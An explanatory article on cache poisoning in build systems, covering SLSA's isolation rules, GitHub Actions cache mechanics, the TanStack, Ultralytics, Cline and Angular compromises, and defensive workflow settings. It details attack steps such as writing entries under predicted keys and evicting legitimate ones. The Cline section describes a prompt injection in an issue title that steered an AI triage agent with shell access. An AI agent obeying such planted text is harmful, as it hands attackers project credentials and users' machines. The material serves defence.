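# Cache poisoning and contamination between jobs, from software builds to training clusters

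## What SLSA requires of a build environment

In cache poisoning, an attacker plants a false file in a store that other jobs trust, and a later job runs it or ships it. A job here is one run of a build, test or training program, from launch to exit. Cache poisoning is one form of contamination between jobs, in which one job changes what a later job does through something it left behind, such as a cached file, an altered tool on a reused machine, or a stale result on a shared disk. Both problems arise because build systems and machine-learning training clusters keep machines and intermediate results for later jobs, to save the time it takes to compile code and download libraries.

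Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is a specification that includes a rule against this kind of influence in software builds. An industry group within the Open Source Security Foundation maintains it. Understanding the rule requires knowing a few basic parts of a build system.

### A package, a runner and a cache

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a small JavaScript package. A build turns its source code and the libraries it depends on into the file that users install. The volunteers use GitHub Actions for continuous integration, which means that it builds and tests every change automatically. When one of them pushes a change, GitHub Actions starts a job on a runner, the machine that executes the job's commands. Every runner that GitHub hosts is a new virtual machine, except the single-CPU runner, which is a container on a shared virtual machine.

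A new machine has none of the package's libraries, and downloading them for every job is slow, so the job uses a cache, a store of results that outlives the job. In the worked example in GitHub's *cache action usage*, the job looks for a stored entry under a cache key, which combines the machine's operating system, a fixed label and a SHA-256 hash of `package-lock.json`, the file that lists the exact version of every library. Any edit to that file changes the hash, and therefore the key. If an entry exists under the key, the job copies the stored files onto the machine. Otherwise it downloads the libraries, and the cache step saves them under the new key after the job succeeds. The maintainers can also list fallback keys. After a miss, the job then restores the most recent entry whose key starts with the right prefix, even though an older version of the lock file may have produced it.

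This procedure does not check the stored files. The key describes what the job requested, and GitHub neither signs nor verifies the files it returns.

When the maintainers publish a release, they attach provenance, a signed statement of which platform built the package, from what source and how. A user's tools can check the signature, that the platform is one they accept, and that the source is the official repository, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever uploaded the package. But if the build uses a cached library that an earlier job swapped, the package is compromised even though the platform, repository and commit in the provenance are all correct.

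In SLSA's notation, the official build parameters *P* without interference produce a file with hash *X*, and the attacker's parameters *P′* produce a file with hash *Y*. The attacker wants provenance that pairs *P* with *Y*. They can either run a build with *P′* and falsify its provenance, or interfere with the legitimate build so that *P* yields *Y* and the provenance needs no forging. Isolation between jobs defends against this interference.

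SLSA grades build platforms by how much tampering they prevent. Build L1 requires only that provenance exist, which helps to catch mistakes. At Build L2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. Build L3 adds protection against tampering during the build and is the only level that requires isolation. The gap between L2 and L3 mattered in May 2026, when attackers published malicious TanStack packages with valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) points out that npm, the registry that distributed them, offers provenance only at L2.

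### The five guarantees

The L3 requirement is called "Isolated". Its wording in version 1.2, the current version, matches the version 1.0 text in SLSA's *Producing artifacts*. SLSA (2025) presented version 1.2 as backwards compatible with 1.1, so the version change alone does not invalidate an older judgement about a platform's isolation.

The requirement calls for an environment "free of unintended external influence", meaning that the build itself must have requested any outside influence. This applies even between builds of the same project, so a project's test job must not affect its release job unless the release job requested it. The requirement then lists five guarantees that the build platform must provide.

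Builds must not have access to the platform's secrets, especially the key that signs provenance. SLSA gives the example of a platform that signs provenance on the same machine that runs the build steps, where a malicious process could use the key to sign a false statement. Moving signing into the control plane prevents this. The control plane is the part of the platform that starts jobs and records what they did, and the people who define builds have no access to it. The requirement does not cover secrets that maintainers give to a job, such as a test database password. Maintainers are responsible for protecting those.

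Builds that overlap in time must not influence one another. The specification mentions one process altering another's memory, but its worked example is simpler. A platform runs all of a project's builds on one machine as one Linux user, and a malicious build waits for a legitimate one to start, then replaces that build's source files. The provenance still names the original files. Running each build in its own virtual machine prevents this, but SLSA does not require it. Its questions for platform assessors list virtual machines, containers and sandboxed processes as possible ways to separate builds. SLSA therefore does not automatically rule out GitHub's single-CPU runners, which use containers, but an assessor should ask how strong the container boundary is.

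SLSA requires that one build not persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build, which is what people usually mean by a clean build. To meet this requirement, the platform must provide an ephemeral environment, meaning one that it creates for a single job and does not use again. Without it, an attacker can run a build that replaces `make`, the program many projects use to run their build steps, and every later build on that machine then runs the attacker's `make` on legitimate source code. Where several machines share the work of one build, SLSA counts all of them as the build environment, so reusing a single worker is enough to break the guarantee.

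SLSA also requires that no build be able to inject false entries into a cache that another build uses. Builds may still share a cache, since SLSA's definition of a build cache allows a build to share it with any later build on the platform. SLSA shows two ways in which an attacker can produce a false entry. Both involve a source file, `auth.cc`, which calls a function named `CheckAuth` to decide whether a user may proceed.

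- In one case, the cache key is a hash of the source file and nothing else. The attacker compiles the unmodified file with a compiler flag that replaces the call to `CheckAuth` with the value "true". The result lands under exactly the key that an honest build will compute, and the next honest build picks up a program with no access check in it. A better key prevents this. It should cover the compiler and the command line as well as the source, and in general every input, the inputs to those inputs, and so on down.
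- In the other, the key is complete, but build jobs can write to the cache directly. The attacker watches an honest build, notes the key it used, and writes a malicious object file under that key. No improvement to the key helps here, because the attacker never has to compute it honestly. So SLSA also wants either a cache that only the control plane can write to, or Build L3 provenance for each entry.

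Under the remaining guarantee, the platform must not open services that allow remote influence on a build unless the provenance lists every such interaction as an external parameter, meaning an input that whoever starts the build can set. Some platforms let a project's owner log in to a running build over SSH to debug it, and an attacker who took over the owner's account could use the same access to alter a release. SLSA allows this feature but requires the session to appear in the provenance, where a user's tools will find an unexpected parameter and reject the package.

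### The test of identical output

The specification's ban on false cache entries includes a test: the build's output "MUST be identical whether or not the cache is used". A strength of this wording is that it doesn't mention an attacker, so a cache that returns an outdated library by mistake also fails the test.

SLSA's requirement that a build produce identical output with or without the cache is hard to apply literally. Many builds produce different bytes on each run even without a cache, because a timestamp or the order of files in an archive changes. Build L3 does not require reproducible builds, in which the same inputs give bit-for-bit the same output, though SLSA lists them as something a future level might demand. If a package is not reproducible, a mismatch between its cached and uncached builds may be innocent, so the requirement works better as a statement of what the platform's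 design must guarantee than as something a maintainer can check by comparing two hashes. Matching hashes also don't show that a build is safe, because a library that was malicious when the registry served it will be in both builds.

SLSA's assessment questions are more practical for someone who has to judge a platform without running experiments: which caches can builds use, how are those caches filled, and how does the platform validate their contents before use? Builds of the JavaScript package above use a dependency cache that the jobs themselves fill, and the platform does not validate its contents. This does not prove that anyone has poisoned the cache, but it means the cache's safety depends entirely on who can write to it.

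### A new machine can restore a bad cache

A fresh environment does not guarantee a clean cache, and platforms advertise fresh environments far more readily than clean caches. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, jobs on its hosted runners start from a clean image, but any job that can read a cache restores the contents as they are, and GitHub advises users to treat the restored files as untrusted input. These files come from earlier jobs and can overwrite programs that the current job runs next. The TanStack release jobs, for example, ran on GitHub-hosted runners and restored a poisoned package store.

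Even a platform with no cache can run a job on a machine where someone has replaced `make`.

SLSA counted the TanStack compromise as a breach of the fresh-environment guarantee as well as the cache guarantee, because the attacker's code persisted from one run to another through the cache. That seems to be the right reading of the text, since a later build's environment did change. Knowing that every job gets a new virtual machine is therefore not enough to show that a build meets the fresh-environment guarantee, unless one also knows what the job loads after it starts.

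### What the requirement leaves out

Build L3 protects the builds of well-meaning developers, but it does not stop those developers from making unsafe choices. A build script that downloads a program from an unknown website and runs it can meet the requirement, because the script itself specifies the download. SLSA rates each artifact separately, so an L3 package may contain libraries with no provenance. An unpoisoned cache returns the library that the job would otherwise have downloaded, but that library may be unsafe. The threat model also excludes the platform's own staff, so users have to decide whether to trust them.

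The most awkward omission concerns self-hosted runners, machines that a project's own team supplies and connects to the build service. The requirement does not prohibit a build from calling a self-hosted runner or a remote execution service outside the platform's trust boundary. SLSA's requirements for the runner depend on its role in generating the provenance. If the runner generates the provenance, it must meet all the requirements. If the runner and platform both contribute, or the platform gives the runner credentials to do so, both must meet them. If the platform generates the provenance alone and only calls the runner for individual tasks, SLSA places no requirements on the runner. This is consistent, since the levels measure how far the provenance can be trusted, but a contaminated runner can still damage the package in this last case. Someone reviewing an L3 claim should therefore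 ask where each step physically ran.

An isolated build need not be hermetic, which roughly means running with no network access and declaring all inputs beforehand. It may download anything, as long as no other job or outsider can influence it except through what its own steps request.

SLSA's *Requirements*, from the alpha version of the specification, listed "Ephemeral environment" and "Isolated" as separate rows, both starting at its level 3, and placed "Hermetic" at a level 4 that the current build track does not have. Version 1.0 combined the first two rows. A tick for "Isolated" in a checklist from the alpha period therefore may not mean that the platform's machines are fresh. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a separate draft that is not part of version 1.2, aims to make build platforms themselves open to validation.

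### Poisoning and accident

The attacker in SLSA's threat model acts on purpose, but the same weakness in a cache will produce wrong results with nobody attacking it. Cache poisoning is the deliberate act of writing a false entry that another job will use. Contamination covers the accidents too. (Usage varies: VirtusLab's *Securing a Shared Remote Cache* calls the innocent case "accidental poisoning".)

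Hsu's *Can You Trust Your Build Cache?* traces an example of each to the same flaw, a cache key that does not cover every file the build reads. In the accident, a developer changes an interface in a file the key misses, then rebuilds. Because the key has not changed, the cache returns the old result, and other code compiles against an interface that no longer exists. The failure appears in correct source code, far from its cause, and the developer may lose hours before suspecting the cache.

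The attack uses a shared TypeScript configuration file at the top of the repository, which the cache key does not cover. Someone on a side branch edits the configuration so that the name of a harmless module points to a file of their own, which loads the real module and also runs hostile code. They build first, and their output goes into the shared cache under the same key that the clean main branch will compute. The release job then collects that output without building anything. No one reviewing the main branch would see the change, because it was made only on the side branch.

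Hsu writes for Nx, which sells a build cache with protections against this, and both stories are illustrations rather than reports of incidents. He says his team edited files in several widely used open-source projects and found that in many cases the key stayed the same, but he does not name the projects. Anyone can test the mechanism by editing a suspect file and seeing whether the key changes.

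The two cases need partly different defences. Restricting who may write to the cache stops the person on the side branch but does not help the developer with the stale interface, whose wrong entry came from a trustworthy job. VirtusLab notes that a trusted job can store a wrong result simply because it relied on a tool on its own machine that nobody had declared as an input. A complete key handles both of Hsu's examples but does not stop an attacker who can write directly under a known key. Signing the entries does not fix an incomplete key, because a signature shows who produced the bytes, not whether the key covered everything that affected them.

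## How a poisoned GitHub Actions cache reaches a release

Until June 2026, a job running an outsider's code could sometimes write to a project's dependency cache. That month, GitHub made part of its cache read-only for runs that outsiders can start. Before then, the outsider needed a repository with one job that ran outsiders' code in the context of the default branch, which most projects call `main`, and another that had permission to publish and restored a cache from that same branch. TanStack, which maintains a family of JavaScript libraries, had both jobs in May 2026.

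### How GitHub finds an entry

The key, version and branch determine which cache entry a job receives. The key comes from the workflow, the repository file that defines a set of jobs and the events that start them. The version is a hash of the folders to cache and the compression method, which prevents a job from receiving an archive it cannot unpack. A job can restore entries saved on its own branch or the default branch. A job that tests a pull request (a proposed change) can also restore entries from the branch the change would merge into. A job on `main` cannot restore entries saved on a side branch.

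GitHub searches the job's own branch first. It looks for the exact key, then for keys that begin with it, then for the fallback keys, and then repeats these steps on the default branch.

These limits stop some attacks. The side-branch attack in Hsu's illustration would fail on GitHub, because the release job on `main` could not restore the side branch's cache entry. Entries saved by an ordinary pull request have an even narrower scope, since only re-runs of that pull request can restore them.

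The default branch is the weak point because every other branch reads from its cache. This saves time, since a new branch can start with the libraries that `main` already has. GitHub separates caches by branch, so all the workflows on `main` share one. A project may run a dozen there, including the release, a nightly build, the tests after each merge, and a job that labels new issues. They all read from the same cache, and until June 2026 they could all write to it.

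An outsider cannot push to `main` but can trigger some events that start a workflow in the context of `main`. The best known is `pull_request_target`, which fires when someone opens a pull request, including one from a fork (a copy of the repository under another account). The workflow runs with the project's permissions so that it can, for example, attach a label. This is harmless as long as the workflow runs only the project's code. If it also fetches and builds the proposed change, the outsider's code runs in the context of `main`. Opening an issue can also start a workflow in that context.

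### Why a read-only job could still write

Maintainers who needed to build outsiders' code this way usually gave the job a read-only repository token and no secrets. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), the security researcher Adnan Khan explained why this was unsafe, though he had previously believed otherwise.

The permissions that a workflow declares apply to the repository token. Cache traffic uses a different credential, which GitHub gives to every job when it starts, even if the workflow has no cache step. Code running in the job can use that credential to save an entry under any key it chooses. GitHub's server enforced the entry's branch scope, but it accepted the key and the version as the job sent them. It did not compute the lock file's hash itself, so a key containing the right hash was no evidence that the entry came from that lock file.

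Giving two workflows different cache keys does not separate them, because a job in one can write an entry under the other's key. In the attack on the AI coding tool Cline, the issue-triage workflow and the nightly release used the same key (Willison, 2026), but such an attack does not require a shared key.

Khan found that the restore step unpacked the whole archive without checking that the files belonged to the folders the workflow had asked for, so an entry that should have held libraries could overwrite other files, including build scripts. Reinstalling the libraries straight after restoring them, as Cline's nightly workflow did, would not have protected against the proof-of-concept tool that Khan published, because that tool hid its code outside the library folder.

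Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one takes a token with more rights than a locked-down job has. An attacker therefore had to use a key that had no entry, either by predicting the key a future update would use or by getting GitHub to discard the legitimate entry first.

Khan pointed out that the malicious code could also come from a compromised library instead of a pull request, if a locked-down job on `main` installed that library.

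### What changed in 2024 and 2025

GitHub changed the cache three times before the TanStack attack. One change made poisoning harder, one altered how keys match, and the last made poisoning much easier.

In early 2024 a job's cache credential could write to the cache for six hours, even after the job had finished. Khan reported this, and GitHub answered that his findings "do not present a significant security risk". The six hours mattered in his first demonstration, in March 2024, on the repository of Angular, Google's web framework. GitHub enforced the cache's 10 GB limit about once a day, so he filled the cache with junk in the evening and kept trying overnight to claim the keys that GitHub freed when it deleted old entries. The attack worked, but it also broke Angular's builds because the planted file was a few days out of date. Around the end of 2024 GitHub stopped accepting writes after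 a job ended. An attacker then had to do everything while a job was running, which gave maintainers a better chance of noticing a run that behaved oddly.

GitHub moved the cache to a new service in spring 2025. According to Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026), every key has since worked as a prefix, even in a workflow that lists no fallback keys. If no entry matches the key exactly, GitHub returns one whose key starts with it and has extra characters at the end. A comment in Cline's nightly workflow described it as reusing libraries only on an exact match with the lock file, which was no longer strictly true under the new service. When a key ends in a full hash, a legitimate job has little reason to save a longer key that starts with it, so a maintainer who sees such a match in a log should investigate.

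On 20 November 2025, GitHub began to enforce the 10 GB limit immediately by deleting the entries that had gone unused the longest. A job that wrote enough junk could now push out legitimate entries and save its own under the same keys in a single run. Paying for a larger cache only raises the amount of junk required. Khan, who has a researcher's interest in the subject, says this change made poisoning easier than ever. His reasoning is hard to fault, because attackers had needed to finish within one job since the 2024 change, and immediate deletion let them do so.

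### The TanStack compromise, step by step

The times below are in UTC and come from Tanner Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), which TanStack published on the day of the attack.

On 10 May 2026 the attacker forked the repository of TanStack Router, one of the libraries, and gave the fork an unrelated name so it would not show up in searches. At about 10:49 the next morning they opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". TanStack's main test workflow did not run, because it used the ordinary `pull_request` event, and GitHub holds back jobs that a newcomer triggers this way until a maintainer approves them. A second workflow, which measured the library's size with the change applied, used `pull_request_target`, so it ran at once without approval.

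The people who wrote that second workflow had seen the danger and split the work into two jobs. One built the outsider's code with read-only permissions, and the other used trusted code to post a comment. A note in the file explained the split. But the build job called a shared setup step that used the cache, and because that step was in a different TanStack repository, someone reviewing only the workflow file would not have seen the cache. Linsley still listed the setup step's use of the cache action as unconfirmed, but SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reproduces the step as it was before the attack, including its call to the cache action.

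At 11:11 the attacker pushed the malicious commit, and the job built it. At 11:29 GitHub saved a 1.1 GB entry in the cache scope of `main`. The entry was labeled as the store of downloaded packages for the current lock file, and its key was the one the release workflow would compute, because the release called the same setup step. Two minutes later the attacker changed the pull request to match `main`, so it showed no changed files, then closed it and deleted the branch, but the cache entry remained.

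SafeDep counts at least eight pushes over twelve hours. It treats each as a new poisoning, but the earlier ones look more like tests, because a cache entry can't be overwritten and Linsley records only one write under the release's key.

Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The merge started the release workflow on a new GitHub-hosted machine, which restored the poisoned store. A minute later, another merge started a second release run, which also restored it. In both runs, the attacker's code executed during the build and test steps.

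TanStack's release workflow published to npm through trusted publishing, a method that registries recommend because it avoids stored passwords. GitHub issues the workflow a short-lived OpenID Connect (OIDC) identity token, which npm accepts. Any code in the workflow could obtain one. The attacker's code read the token from the memory of the runner's process and uploaded packages directly to npm. It published two versions of each of 42 packages, 84 in total, in batches that appeared at 19:20:39 and 19:26:14.

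The workflow skipped TanStack's own publishing step because the malicious code had broken the tests, and GitHub marked both runs as failed. Linsley considers this lucky, because a more careful attacker would have left the tests passing and might have gone unnoticed for hours. An outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50, and TanStack had no alert of its own for packages published under its name.

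SafeDep describes the last step differently, saying the attacker published with a GitHub token stolen from the release run. Linsley's account fits the evidence better because npm recorded the uploads as coming through the release workflow's trusted-publishing identity. SLSA's account also matches Linsley's.

Linsley argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses: a workflow that built a stranger's code, a shared cache, and a token the build could reach. This seems sound for this attack. A maintainer could most easily have spotted the first weakness, because caches are everywhere and any release workflow that can publish must hold some credential. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) reports that the firm's own scanner flagged the combination on 16 April, 25 days before the attack. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the weaknesses had been publicly visible, and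 Khan had described the technique two years before.

SafeDep's checklist for this path could miss vulnerable repositories under the old rules. It has three conditions: a `pull_request_target` workflow fetches the proposed code, the job includes a step that writes to the cache, and a release workflow uses the same keys. A repository that meets all three is at risk, but one that didn't meet the second or third could still be vulnerable, because a job with no cache step could write under any key. The relevant test was whether any job on the default branch ran code or instructions from outside and a privileged job restored a cache from that branch.

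### Three earlier cases

TanStack's attacker followed a known route. The table compares the attacks on Cline and on Ultralytics, a popular AI library written in Python, with Khan's second demonstration on Angular, in `dev-infra`, a repository that holds the Angular team's automation. The Ultralytics row follows *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), by the staff of PyPI, the Python package registry. The main accounts of the Cline attack are Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), written for the company, and Khan's *Clinejection* (2026).

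| Case | Entry point | Cached content | Privileged job that read it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Script injection in a GitHub Actions workflow | Files for the package build | The workflow that publishes to PyPI | Two releases with a cryptocurrency miner and valid provenance; two more through an old API token |
| Cline, December 2025 to February 2026 | Instructions in the title of an issue, which an AI triage agent with shell access would read | Installed JavaScript libraries | The nightly release, which held publishing tokens | An unauthorised release through a stolen npm token; the theft probably went through the cache |
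| Angular `dev-infra`, reported December 2025 | Script injection through the name of a branch | JavaScript packages | A scheduled job that updates dependencies | Khan captured a bot account's token; no malicious release |

Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) describes the Ultralytics injection as known and previously reported. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version stayed up for about twelve hours and the second for about one hour.

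The Cline case is the least certain of the three. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Cline's triage workflow had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read it with permission to run shell commands. Khan reported on 1 January 2026 that an attacker could use a crafted issue title to take control of the nightly release. He had reproduced the first stage in a copy of the repository. He got no useful answer until he published his findings on 9 February, when Cline removed the workflow within half an hour. Cline then tried to revoke its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. Eight days later someone used the token it should have deleted to publish version 2.3.0, which installed an unrelated open-source program, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

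SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how that person got the token, so the method has to be inferred. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan had noticed odd failures in the nightly release, of the kind his own published tool leaves behind. These are good evidence that somebody had poisoned the cache. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the cache but does not claim to have traced the theft.

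The Angular case shows that even a trivial job can be enough to start the attack. The vulnerable workflow only printed some variables for testing, had a read-only token and no secrets, and was one day old when Khan reported it. He used it to replace the cached packages, and the next day the scheduled job restored them and sent him the token of the bot account that proposes dependency updates. That account could not write to Angular's main repository, so Khan argued the remaining step without demonstrating it. The Angular team's rules kept a reviewer's approval in force even if the bot's pull request changed afterwards, so whoever held the token could add a change after the review. Google accepted the argument, classed the finding as a supply-chain compromise and paid him $31,337. The case is therefore evidence that cache poisoning can expose credentials, but weaker evidence about how often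 it would go on to reach a release.

What the attacker steals affects the evidence available to investigators. In Cline's case, and in the second wave at Ultralytics, the attacker stole a long-lived token that worked from anywhere. PyPI's staff could tell the second-wave releases apart because they had no provenance and matched no activity in the repository. Trusted publishing removes that kind of token, but it did not help TanStack, or Ultralytics in the first wave, because the attacker's code ran inside the workflow that the registry trusted, so those packages had valid provenance.

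### Was the provenance wrong?

Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, described the 2024 incident as an attack that had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Socket reported that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped build the signing system, countered that the publishing workflow had produced valid statements and PyPI had verified them. He added that the statements had helped investigators by giving them a signed time and an exact source reference, which supported the theory of a poisoned cache. Woodruff was right on the facts, because the statement correctly recorded where the build ran and from what source.

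After the TanStack attack, several reports said the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, which would mean that a poisoned build had produced packages at the level that promises isolation. SLSA's maintainers replied within the month. They agreed that the signatures were valid and that the provenance correctly recorded the repository, workflow and branch, but said the build platform did not meet the isolation requirement. A platform that did, they said, would have blocked this route. In their view, the attack broke the cache and fresh-environment guarantees, as well as the one that protects the platform's secrets, because the build could reach the identity used for signing.

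Khan had taken the same position in 2024. He quoted the rule against false cache entries and concluded that a GitHub Actions release that uses the cache cannot count as L3, "full stop". To illustrate, he made two releases of a tiny program from the same commit, one of them using a poisoned cache. Both had valid provenance, but the poisoned release printed a different message from the one in the source code.

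The specification's text gives some support to another reading. The isolation requirement forbids only *unintended* influence, and TanStack's release workflow contained a step that restored the cache. One could say this step made the cache's influence intended, just as if the build had downloaded a program from an unknown website. On this reading, the platform ran the workflow as written, and the mistake was in the workflow.

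Nobody seems to have defended that reading in full, but GitHub has come closest in practice. It treated Khan's 2024 findings as no significant risk, and its documentation leaves it to users to limit who writes to the cache. Linsley takes a position somewhere between the two sides. He writes that the release restored the poisoned entry "entirely as designed", and calls the cache's behaviour a known design issue in GitHub Actions that projects must guard against. He also faults TanStack for not auditing its `pull_request_target` workflows.

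The first reading fits the text better. The ban on false cache entries has no exception for builds configured to use the cache. Such an exception would leave the ban with no effect, since every build that uses a cache is configured to do so. TanStack's release was also supposed to install the specific packages listed in its lock file, and it received something else. The build fails SLSA's test of identical output as well, because an uncached run would have downloaded the real packages.

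The comparison with a download still shows what the rule depends on. Suppose TanStack had kept its packages in its own storage bucket, had accidentally let pull requests write to it, and had told the release to fetch them from there. The result for users would have been the same, but SLSA might well count that as a download the build had requested, and the project's own fault. GitHub's cache falls under the rule because it belongs to the platform and the platform gave every job the credential to write to it. If a project has switched off GitHub's cache, a reviewer should therefore ask what replaced it.

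SLSA's claim about the signing identity is easier to dispute than its claim about the cache, because the requirement's wording is less clear on the identity. TanStack had explicitly granted its release workflow the right to obtain an identity token, so a defender of GitHub could count the token among the maintainers' secrets, which the requirement does not cover. But the token let the attacker obtain a valid signature on the provenance, and L3 is meant to keep that ability out of a build's reach.

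npm claims only L2 for its provenance, so no L3 guarantee was broken, and the reports that credited the packages with L3 were wrong. GitHub offers a path to L3, in which a project calls a shared workflow instead of writing its own. According to SLSA, the project must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow. By Khan's argument, calling a shared workflow would not be enough if that workflow restored a cache that other jobs could fill.

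TanStack's malicious versions would have passed even a strict provenance check. The one warning sign SLSA's maintainers point to is that packages appeared during both runs even though the runs failed. The usual provenance verification tools do not check a run's outcome, and an attacker can avoid this sign by leaving the tests passing.

A user cannot inspect the cache either. Provenance identifies the workflow file, which shows whether there is a cache step but not what the step restored. Sometimes even the step is hard to see. In Khan's demonstration, the standard action for installing the Go programming language restored the cache, and that action has turned caching on by default since version 4. In TanStack's case, a setup step kept in another repository restored it.

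## Setting up build caches that a release can trust

Users can't see what a release restored from a cache, but maintainers can control it. They first list which jobs write to and read from each cache. They then build releases without a cache, or from one that a single trusted job fills, and give every other job read-only access. Last, they test the restrictions, because a wrong setting usually produces no error. The steps are the same on any build service, but GitHub's version needs the most explanation because the company changed its rules several times in 2026.

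### List the writers and readers

Searching the workflow files for `actions/cache` finds only the explicit cache steps. GitHub's setup actions for Node, Python, Java, Ruby, Go and .NET can also restore and save packages, and a workflow may call one of them through a shared step in another repository, as TanStack's did. For each job, the list should record the event that starts it, the branch or tag it runs on, whether an outsider can influence anything it runs, and what secrets or publishing rights it has.

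A linter can do a first check of the workflow files. sisaku-security's *Cache Poisoning Rule* flags a workflow that combines an untrusted trigger, a checkout of the proposed code and a cache action. A rule that looks for named actions may miss a cache call inside a shared step, so a clean result does not replace reading the files.

Existing entries need checking too. `gh cache list` prints each entry's key, size, creation time and last use, but not which run saved it. Several people asked for that information when GitHub consulted users on cache isolation. Without it, a maintainer has to compare creation times with the run history, and should investigate any entry on `main` that doesn't match a run expected to save one.

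### Which events can still write

Until 26 June 2026, GitHub gave every job a cache credential that could write. Now, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, a job gets a read-only credential if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's cache. Jobs triggered by seven events can still write to that cache: `push`, `schedule`, `workflow_dispatch`, `repository_dispatch`, `delete`, `registry_package` and `page_build`. Jobs triggered by any other event that runs in the context of the default branch can restore entries but not save them. `pull_request` and `release` jobs can also write, but only to their own scopes.

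This blocks the route TanStack's attacker used, because a `pull_request_target` job can no longer save a cache entry on `main`. It would also have stopped Cline's issue-triage job from poisoning the nightly release. The restriction is part of the credential, so code running in the job cannot bypass it by choosing a different cache key.

Some projects fill caches using `workflow_run`, which starts a workflow after another one finishes. GitHub's announcement mentioned only `workflow_run` jobs that a fork's pull request triggers, but its reference page lists `workflow_run` as read-only without that qualification. A maintainer should assume that `workflow_run` jobs cannot write to the cache, and should fill it from a `push` workflow instead.

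GitHub also tried to keep outsiders' code out of privileged jobs. In June 2026 it released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the action that copies a repository's code onto the runner. By default, this version does not fetch a fork's proposed code in a `pull_request_target` workflow, or in a `workflow_run` workflow that a pull request started (GitHub, 2026). A project that needs the old behaviour must set an input called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which reviewers can search for.

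The new default does not cover scripts that fetch the code with `git` or GitHub's command-line tool, or `issue_comment` workflows. Projects that pin the action to an exact commit, which is otherwise good practice, must upgrade it themselves. GitHub planned to bring the new default to older major versions on 16 July but postponed the change, so upgrading to version 7 is safer than waiting.

*GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that a default block on `pull_request_target` begins on 2 November 2026, alongside controls that let administrators decide who and what may start workflows. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) notes that many of the past year's protections are opt-in for existing organisations, so an older project should check whether each setting is on.

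### Build the release without a cache

The safest release job restores nothing. Had the Ultralytics release workflow done the same, the poisoned cache would not have reached it.

Every job that produces or changes the released files has to run without a cache. Releasing from a tag or a separate branch is not enough, because the job can still restore cache entries from the default branch, even though it cannot restore entries from other tags. Publishing from an uncached job is not enough either if an earlier job compiled the files with a cache.

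Deleting the cache steps may leave a setup action that restores packages by default. GitHub has a setting that covers this case. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, reported on 16 September 2026 that GitHub Actions supports `cache-mode`, which a maintainer can set for a whole workflow or a single job. GitHub had described its behaviour in an earlier proposal:

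- `write` is the default and leaves existing workflows as they were, so the job can restore and save.
- `read` lets the job restore entries but not save them.
- `none` removes access to the cache altogether.

A value set on a job overrides the one set for the workflow. GitHub writes the restriction into the job's credential and its cache service enforces it, so no action or script in the job can bypass it. With `none`, an overlooked cache restore inside a setup action should find nothing. GitHub asked for comments before finalizing the design, so details may have changed and are worth checking against the current reference.

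If, for example, installing the JavaScript package's libraries takes 4 minutes from scratch and 40 seconds from a cache, an uncached release takes 200 seconds longer. At 20 releases a month, that adds about 67 minutes a month, or a little more than 13 hours a year.

Those are hours of machine time, during which people can mostly do other work. If cleaning up after one poisoned release took the maintainers 100 hours, and an hour of runner time cost a hundredth as much as an hour of theirs, the cache would be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of a poisoned release by less than about 0.13 percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance for a typical project, and GitHub's June change has lowered it. But the 100 hours don't include users' losses, so the cache isn't worth having for a package this size.

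A large project can have good reason to use a cache for its releases, provided that only a trusted job can write to it. If a clean build takes three hours and a cached one takes 20 minutes, building 20 releases a month without the cache adds more than 53 hours of build time, and an urgent security fix reaches users 2 hours and 40 minutes later.

### Let one job fill the cache

A trusted writer is the only job or account allowed to add entries to a cache that others can only read. On GitHub, the natural choice is a small job that runs after each push to `main`. The workflow below fills a cache for the JavaScript package and gives any other job in the same file read-only access by default.

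```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]

cache-mode: read

jobs:
  fill-cache:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    cache-mode: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: npm ci --ignore-scripts
      - uses: actions/cache/save@v6
        with:
          path: ~/.npm
          key: npm-${{ runner.os }}-${{ hashFiles('package-lock.json') }}
```

The job does not restore an older cache entry before it downloads. If it started from the most recent one, as a workflow with fallback keys does, a bad file in that entry could be copied into the new one and remain there through each update of the lock file.

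The job that writes the cache also does nothing except download and save. The combined cache action saves at the end of a job, after the build and tests have run, when any library might have altered the files. Saving straight after the download avoids that, and the `--ignore-scripts` option stops libraries from running their installation scripts. The tests belong in another job because the cache credential works for the whole job, so code that runs after the save step could still add entries under other keys.

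A plausible set of permissions for the whole project looks like this:

| Job | Starting event | `cache-mode` | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the package cache | Push to `main` | `write` | It is the only writer on `main` |
| Tests after a merge, nightly tests | Push, schedule | `read` | They run every library's code and could write by default |
| Tests of pull requests | `pull_request` | `read` or `write` | Anything they save stays with that pull request |
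| Issue labelling, AI triage | A new issue | `none` | Outsiders control the input, and the job needs no libraries |
| Release | Merge or tag | `none`, or `read` if a clean build is too slow | It must not depend on files from an untrusted job |

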